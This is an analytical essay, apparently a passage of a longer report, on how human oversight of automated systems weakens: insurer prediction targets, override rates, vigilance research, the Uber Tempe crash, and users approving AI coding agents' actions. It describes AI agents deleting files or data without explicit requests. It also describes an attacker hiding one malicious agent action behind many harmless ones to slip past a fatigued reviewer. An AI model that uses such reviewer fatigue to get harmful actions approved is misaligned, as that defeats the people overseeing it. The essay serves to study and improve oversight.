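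Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Managers also questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Her firing therefore can't be attributed to the target alone.

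Lynch and two other former case managers said the company refused most requests for extensions and staff did not always dare to ask for one. If a case manager disagrees with the tool but doesn't ask, the company has no record of the disagreement, and the tool looks more accurate than staff believe it is.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said the predicted stays "are estimates only".

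There were also good reasons to question long stays. For decades, nursing homes had profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and patients generally want to go home, where they have a lower risk of infection. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful and objected only to the way managers applied it.

### How a prediction can confirm itself

In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. More than a year later, a federal judge found that it owed her for more than three further weeks of treatment. The prediction almost perfectly matched the number of days the insurer had initially paid for, even though it was more than three weeks shorter than the care the judge thought she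 was entitled to.

If a tool predicts 17 days of care and staff must end care on day 17, the measured prediction error is zero, however long the patient needed care. The measured error would be zero for each of four patients with that prediction, even if they actually needed 12, 17, 22 and 37 days.

| When care ends | Total days | Difference from prediction | Average error per patient | Needed days not provided |
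|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the patient is ready | 88 | +29% | 7.5 days | 0 |
| When the patient is ready, but no later than day 17 | 63 | −7% | 1.25 days | 25 |
| On day 17 for everyone | 68 | 0% | 0 days | 25 |

The last rule makes the tool look perfect. It deprives two patients of 25 days of care and keeps another in the nursing home five days too long. The second rule avoids the five extra days but still makes the average error look one-sixth of its actual size.

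Ross and Herman do not report that naviHealth used how close actual stays were to predicted ones as proof of the tool's accuracy. But the company had published no studies of how well nH Predict performed in practice, and any internal comparison with stays that its own staff had shortened would have been poor evidence of accuracy.

The database may have a similar problem. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on family support and what a patient can afford. The records therefore show when earlier patients left, which may have been before they were ready. If a company adds stays it has cut short to such a database, later predictions will shorten too.

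### The Senate inquiry and the lawsuit

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined an earlier step, when insurers decide whether to approve care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility before it begins. UnitedHealth's insurance business denied 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing homes alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

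The company was automating parts of the process during this period. In early 2021 it tested a model that led to faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This may be true, but reviewers who deferred to the model would also have worked faster and, if it favoured denial, denied more requests.

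The subcommittee did not settle whether predictive technology or human discretion caused the denials, but it called the data troubling in either case. It warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" algorithms' recommendations, and recommended that Medicare expand its rules to prevent undue influence on these clinicians.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company renamed naviHealth as Home & Community Care in 2024.

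The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show how much the target mattered to their jobs. The company objected that one of the families' questions rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court left that dispute for later.

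UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all the allegations and opposes letting the families represent other patients. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September the court asked both sides to propose new deadlines. As of mid-October, Georgetown Law's list of major filings included no ruling on whether the case could proceed as a class action and no finding on how UnitedHealth had used the tool.

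### What successful appeals reveal

Patients can appeal when an insurer stops paying for their stay, and outside contractors working for Medicare hear these appeals. The contractors have no length-of-stay target, so their decisions are a more independent check than the insurer's own reviews.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, reports the families' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict is the lawsuit's claim, based on these reversals. Out of 100,000 denials, these figures would mean that patients appealed 200, that 180 of those were reversed, and that nobody outside the company checked the other 99,800.

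More patients appeal when insurers refuse to approve care in advance. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

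As with users' appeals to platforms, the people who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to or have nobody to do it for them. Reviewing randomly chosen unappealed denials would give a better estimate.

Insurers can also influence who appeals. Lynch told Ross and Herman that naviHealth tracked each case manager's appeals and that her supervisor had said to her, "Your appeals are high." Supervisors wanted case managers to ask patients why they had appealed, and one former case manager refused because asking felt "almost like a threat". NaviHealth said it asked in order to identify unresolved problems and improve its service.

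Another former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. She estimated that patients who won got three or four days before the next denial. The company said that circumstances can change between reviews, for example when someone installs a wheelchair ramp, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor.

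The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealth working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to find and correct its mistakes. It could also approve care only for the patients most likely to appeal and win, which would lower its reversal rate without helping anyone else. The subcommittee did not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

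### The Home Office tool and VioGén

An employer can discourage overrides without setting a target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should deal with next and what action to take. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training manuals for the tool through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the manuals, officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing and by ticking boxes. Officials who accepted one didn't have to give a reason. They clicked a button and confirmed that they had updated the case on other systems.

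Written reasons for rejections help developers find the tool's errors. But if accepting needs no explanation, a busy official with slight doubts has a reason to accept, much as a user may approve an AI agent's action because it takes one click. The Home Office would then have detailed reasons for the rejections and none for the acceptances, so it could not tell whether an official had agreed with a recommendation or accepted it to save time. The department said that officials reviewed every recommendation on its merits. The reporting does not establish that the department designed the form to raise acceptance, or how much the form affected officials' decisions.

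Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's result in about 95% of cases, and the New York Times gave the same figure in 2024.

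This could mean that VioGén is usually right, or that officers rarely question it. Raising the risk level also commits the police to more protection, so a force with too few officers has a reason not to raise it. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that the software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These cases show how serious a missed error can be, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because the review covered only women who had been killed.

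Later attacks are also an imperfect test of VioGén, but the problem is the opposite of the one with nH Predict. If a high score leads police to protect someone and that protection prevents an attack, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### The case for limiting overrides

Employees can make a good tool's decisions worse, for example by overreacting to a recent tragedy or treating some groups more harshly than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who received an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial.

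The researchers faced a problem like the one in the nursing homes. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who received similar cases but released different shares of defendants.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

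A limit on overrides would therefore improve the decisions of most of these judges but worsen those of the best. An employer can avoid this problem by measuring the results of each person's overrides and restricting only the people whose overrides do harm. This requires measuring results with an outcome that the recommendation does not determine.

Case managers at naviHealth also had information the tool lacked, such as whether a patient could climb the stairs at home. Some may still have extended stays unnecessarily. UnitedHealth could justify a strict limit by showing that patients who left on the predicted date had no more falls or returns to hospital than similar patients who stayed longer.

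## How workload and thin staffing reduce attention

Overseers can miss more errors even when nobody has set a target or told them to hold back. Attention falls during long, uneventful work, and employers influence how far it falls through the length of shifts, the number of items each person checks and the number of people sharing a job. Employers usually set these to save money or get more done, but their choices can also improve an oversight figure, because an overseer who isn't paying attention rarely intervenes.

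### Detection falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943 (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes. Skips made up about 1% of the movements, the same as the system's error rate in the earlier worked example.

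After the first 30 minutes, people missed many more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session, which lasted up to two hours. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored their performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraging participants to try harder sharply improved their detection. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference.

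The telephone message may have worked because of what it said or because it broke the monotony. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count it as an interruption, like the break. They add that feedback on performance also reduced the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive did not. An employer probably can't make up for a long shift by reminding people to stay alert.

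Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became worse at recognising one. People may also stop watching for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep. Recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues summarise support reluctance and these lapses as explanations more consistently than worse recognition.

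### How lapses lower the intervention count

Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who has stopped watching produces neither hits nor false alarms. If an overseer stops watching for a share *a* of the time and otherwise works as before, the intervention rate becomes:

R = (1 − a)·[e·h + (1 − e)·f]

The missed-error rate rises to:

e·[1 − (1 − a)·h]

In the worked example, an overseer who looks away a third of the time gives the following results for 10,000 situations.

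| Scenario | Interventions | Missed errors | Interventions that catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | about 140 | 10 | 65% |
| Overseer looks away a third of the time | about 93 | 40 | 65% |
| Overseer coached to intervene less | about 70 | 40 | 86% |
| System errs half as often | about 95 | 5 | 47% |

From the intervention count alone, an outsider could hardly tell the distracted overseer from software that errs half as often, although the distracted overseer misses eight times as many errors. The outsider would also find no instruction or bonus scheme. The calculation assumes that errors are brief. A driver who looks up from a phone will still notice that the car is stuck, but may look up too late to stop the car from hitting someone.

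The signal detection formulas don't identify the cause either. For the distracted overseer, they give a *d′* of 2.97 instead of 3.86 and a *c* of 1.23 instead of 0.65. These values suggest that the overseer has become worse at recognising errors and more reluctant to act, but their judgement is unchanged when they are watching.

The timing of interventions could help show whether a drop in their number comes from long shifts or better software. If long shifts are the cause, interventions should become less frequent as a shift goes on and pick up again after a break, as detection did in Mackworth's test. Better software should lower the count from the start of a shift. An annual total would hide the difference, but companies could look for it in the logs they already keep.

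### Rare errors are easier to miss

Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that radiologists and airport screeners have a different task, because the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on. A content reviewer can also look at a post for as long as they choose. All of these people could in principle search every image or post thoroughly, however rare the target is.

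In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial baggage-screening task to test whether people do this. When targets fell from 50% of the bags to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Someone who missed 5% of common targets, for example, would miss 20% of rare ones.

Researchers have found this effect many times since. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when the targets appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible, and in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others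 improved the detection of rare ones, but rarity affected performance more than reward did.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in most of the analyses.

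Earlier research had attributed these misses to people needing more evidence before reporting a target and to incomplete searches. If Dewis and colleagues are right, rare errors are hard to catch partly because long runs of images without a target are boring. They conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. Their evidence depends on people's own reports of mind wandering, and their participants searched for a T, which is much easier to spot than a weapon in a suitcase.

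Mind wandering also raised the false-alarm rate in this experiment, whereas a lapse by a safety driver lowers it. The difference probably arises because participants had to press one of two keys for every display, so careless answers could be wrong in either direction. A safety driver who isn't paying attention does nothing, and the car keeps driving. Inattention therefore lowers the intervention count most reliably where doing nothing lets the system continue.

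### Why a more reliable system is harder to oversee

Improving a system makes its errors rarer, and so harder to catch, and gives overseers a reason to trust it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who performed the task by hand.

Some evidence also comes from real workplaces. *Understanding Is Key* found that rail signallers who trusted their automation more were more content to leave it unmonitored, and intervened less often. But these signallers also understood the automation better, so some may have known when they could safely leave it alone. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 people and found that their minds wandered just as much when the automation was less reliable. The group was small, but the result suggests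 that reliability may affect oversight more through trust than through boredom.

A system that is harder to oversee can still be safer overall. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so missed targets per thousand bags fell by 92%. Missed errors increase only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. But a hit rate measured when errors were common will overstate the share that overseers catch once errors are rare.

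A better system can justify less checking as well as a higher bar for intervening. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks drafts written by AI and wants to minimise the total time lost, including time that other people later spend dealing with missed errors. If *κ* is the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, the best checking time *V* is:

V = κ·ln(e / e₀)

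e₀ = κ / (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair)

Below the error rate *e₀*, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. This puts *e₀* at about 0.85% and gives the following results for 1,000 drafts.

| Error rate of the drafts | Checking time per draft | Hit rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
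|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0 | 5 |

Corrections fall by 87% between the first two rows, but just as many errors get through. The worker has used the whole improvement to save time, which may be reasonable. A company would still be wrong to present the fall in corrections as a gain in safety, even though nobody had tried to influence the figure.

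This model assumes that the worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believed the rate was 1% when it was actually 10% would check each draft for only about 50 seconds and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts. Lijo tested the effect of such excessive trust on an AI reviewer. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment did not include people, who might respond less strongly to a stated error rate.

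People often form this belief from their own experience. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a second study, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect with no visible sign of failure. They found and fixed 12 of 24 of these defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly.

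### When checking more actions catches fewer errors

An organisation worried about missed errors may ask its overseers to check more. For an AI agent, this means raising the escalation rate, the share of actions the system sends to a person for a decision. But agents can act faster than people can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

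Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this problem. An automated guard scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring actions proceed and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope·max(0, ℓ − C))

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C* reviews. After that, each review lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until reliability reaches the floor, *r_min*. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 0.6 at the 45th review and 0.2 from the 65th onward.

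Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or installing software. At each capacity, the fewest dangerous actions got through at an escalation rate below 100%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
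| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best guard sends 80 actions to the reviewer and lets 45 proceed unreviewed. Some of those 45 are dangerous, but sending them too would tire the reviewer, who would then miss a larger number of dangerous actions than the guard lets through.

As with the tired overseer in the earlier example, review coverage would improve while oversight got worse. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous. When the reviewer checks every action, coverage rises from 64% to 100%, but the number of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls from about 48 to about 36.

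An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions would send the reviewer 44 of them first. The malicious action would be the 45th review and have a 40% chance of getting through. If the guard escalated only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer would still be alert when the malicious one arrived.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to observations of real reviewers. If reviewers did not tire, checking everything would be best, so the result follows from the assumption and is not independent evidence for it. One author also labelled all 125 actions, and other people might have labelled many differently. When Turan had language models label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

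The model leaves out two effects that laboratory research suggests are important. The first is recovery. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a break, but the model's reviewer never does, so breaks would make a higher escalation rate safer than Turan's figures suggest. The second is the rarity of dangerous actions. They make up two-thirds of the actions in the simulation, whereas most of what a real coding agent does is harmless. Sending the reviewer more harmless actions would make the dangerous ones rarer and more tiring to find. Data on how people respond to real permission prompts are a better guide than the simulation to where the limit lies.

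### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed it not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting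 and still prevent the crash.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

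#### One driver instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One was the safety driver, and the other recorded unusual events and the car's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers.

Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that having only one person in each car let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and there was nobody else in the car to notice a danger or remind her of her responsibilities.

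A second employee might not have prevented the crash. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a failed attempt to improve the detection of rare targets by having two people search together. In a car, however, the second person can also watch the driver, and would probably have noticed a television show playing during the trip, long before Herzberg stepped into the road.

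Uber could also have noticed the problem by watching its own videos, because a camera in the car filmed the driver. Supervisors rarely watched them, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

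#### Why the driver was not watching

The NTSB ruled out tiredness as a factor in the crash, so the driver's workload that evening had not worn her out. She had not gradually lost concentration during a long watch either. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which the performance of Mackworth's participants declined, and her phone had been streaming since before the trip began.

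The NTSB called the Uber test driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, which it said becomes more likely as automation improves. She had completed the same 11.2-mile test route 73 times in self-driving mode. So many uneventful trips could have convinced her that she did not need to watch, although that does not excuse streaming a show, which Uber prohibited. One driver's behaviour also cannot show how much the route contributed.

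However, Uber's software was not especially reliable. Days after the crash, the New York Times reported that the cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention. At that rate, 73 laps of the route would have required about 63 interventions. This estimate is rough, since the target covered the whole Arizona programme and many interventions may have been precautionary. But if the driver's experience was roughly average, she had seen the car need help many times. An overseer may therefore become complacent even about a system that often fails, as long as the failures are harmless.

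#### The pressure on miles per intervention

The newspaper also reported that Uber's team in Arizona was under pressure to improve miles per intervention and was preparing a demonstration for chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi. Uber said the second employee's job had been to collect feedback on the car's performance. This fits the NTSB's description of someone recording events on a laptop, but the NTSB also considered that person a safeguard.

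These reports are evidence that managers cared about the figure while drivers were working alone, but not that Uber removed the second employee to improve it. The reason Uber gave the NTSB concerned the number of cars it could test, and that would be enough to explain the cut.

The change could have improved the figure anyway. A driver with nobody watching can look away more easily, and takes over less often as a result. If Uber's drivers had all spent a third of their time looking down and had missed every error during that time, miles per intervention would have risen by half, from 13 to 19.5, with the same software. The crash would have barely affected the figure, because a fatal error adds at most one intervention to the count, the same as an unnecessary tap on the brake.

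## Human approval of AI agents' actions

Uber's test car kept driving while its safety driver looked at her phone. An AI agent that sends a permission prompt waits for its user to answer, so the user can't miss a decision by looking away. But approving usually takes one click, and a user can approve an action without reading the prompt.

### Approval as a safety assurance

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, install software and change live systems. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode it asks the user to approve or refuse most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. If an agent asks before every risky action, an organisation that logs the answers can truthfully say that a person approved every risky action the agent took.

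Companies offer this approval as a safeguard. Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code listed "Sensitive operations require explicit approval" among the core protections, and made users responsible for checking commands before approving them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists user confirmations as a protection against both the agent's own mistakes and attacks that plant instructions on web pages. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, and before 100% of financial transactions. These figures don't measure how carefully users checked the actions.

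Governments recommend approval too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in other countries, recommends mandatory human approval for decision-making steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments. It also warns that people tire of alerts and advises organisations to audit how well their approvals work.

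Users can judge an action only if the prompt shows what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

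The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. The reports are not a random sample, so they don't show how often damage happens. Better prompts would address only the smaller group. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and points out side effects.

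### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic saw this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many prompts.

That may be right, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for safe actions. Suppose an agent sends a user 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and the user refuses 30.

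| User | Dangerous actions refused | Safe actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Both users have the same approval rate, although one lets nine dangerous actions through. A user who judged every prompt perfectly would approve 99% and look more careless than either of them. Unless more than 3% of prompts are for dangerous actions, a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users miss any, and Anthropic did not publish that percentage.

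Anthropic also compared permission prompts with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that many users read the plans. But users may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so they would reject plans more often than routine commands even if they read both equally closely.

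The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% between the two reports is also ambiguous, because users may have paid less attention or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of trust, because they can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Users can also intervene by interrupting the agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes research by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Someone who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong may be overseeing it well despite a very high approval rate. Interrupting doesn't help when an action, such as deleting a file, finishes before the user can react.

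The approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so nobody could claim that a person had approved every risky action in them.

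### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure users' hit rate, researchers need to know which actions are dangerous, so Anthropic ran a study in which the dangerous action was planted. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

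The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
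|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

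Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. The decline in testers' refusals fits the vigilance research and Turan's assumption that reviewers wear out. However, testers who spend less time on each prompt reach their fiftieth sooner, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

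The artificial setting may have contributed. Testers whose own files are not at risk have less reason to read a command closely, although people may also try harder than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. With so many testers, the average hit rate is precise to about two percentage points either way. But because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results don't show whether a few testers are careful or many are occasionally careful.

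Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Without the false-alarm rates, we also can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to refuse.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results while announcing that automated review would become the default. Anthropic wrote the rules that the automated reviewer applies, so the test may have favoured the reviewer if the dangerous commands closely matched those rules. None of these problems seems likely to explain the whole 75-percentage-point gap, but people might do much better than 13.6% in other circumstances.

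In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Participants denied the seven actions that went beyond the task about 60% of the time, and the actions that the task required about 6% of the time. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

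Yan's participants had an easier job because the prompts described every action in plain language, 39% of the actions should have been denied, and there were too few prompts to cause much fatigue. Phoning an airport is also far less dangerous than the commands in Anthropic's test, so the two hit rates measure different things.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10, separately, on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a database a business was using.

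The agent caused harm of at least that severity without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people who were doing their own work and had something to lose.

But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the automated ones. The flagged manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm and the flagged automated ones 72, so automated review would look worse overall. Its advantage disappears if the systems flag automated sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen if automated sessions run longer and so contain more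 to flag, but Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates.

Users also chose for themselves between manual approval and automated review. In March Anthropic had written that automated review was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the systems where an agent could do the most damage. More serious harm could then occur in manual sessions even if the people approving actions were more careful than the automated reviewer.

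The grading could favour automated review in another way. When Anthropic examined the actions that its automated reviewer had wrongly allowed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A grading model with the same weakness would record such an action as requested by the user, and the session would not be counted. People could check for this by grading a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

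The result could still be right despite these problems. The difference is large and in the same direction as the experiment's, so it is some evidence for automated review, though weaker than a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would provide.

### What Claude Code's automated reviewer misses

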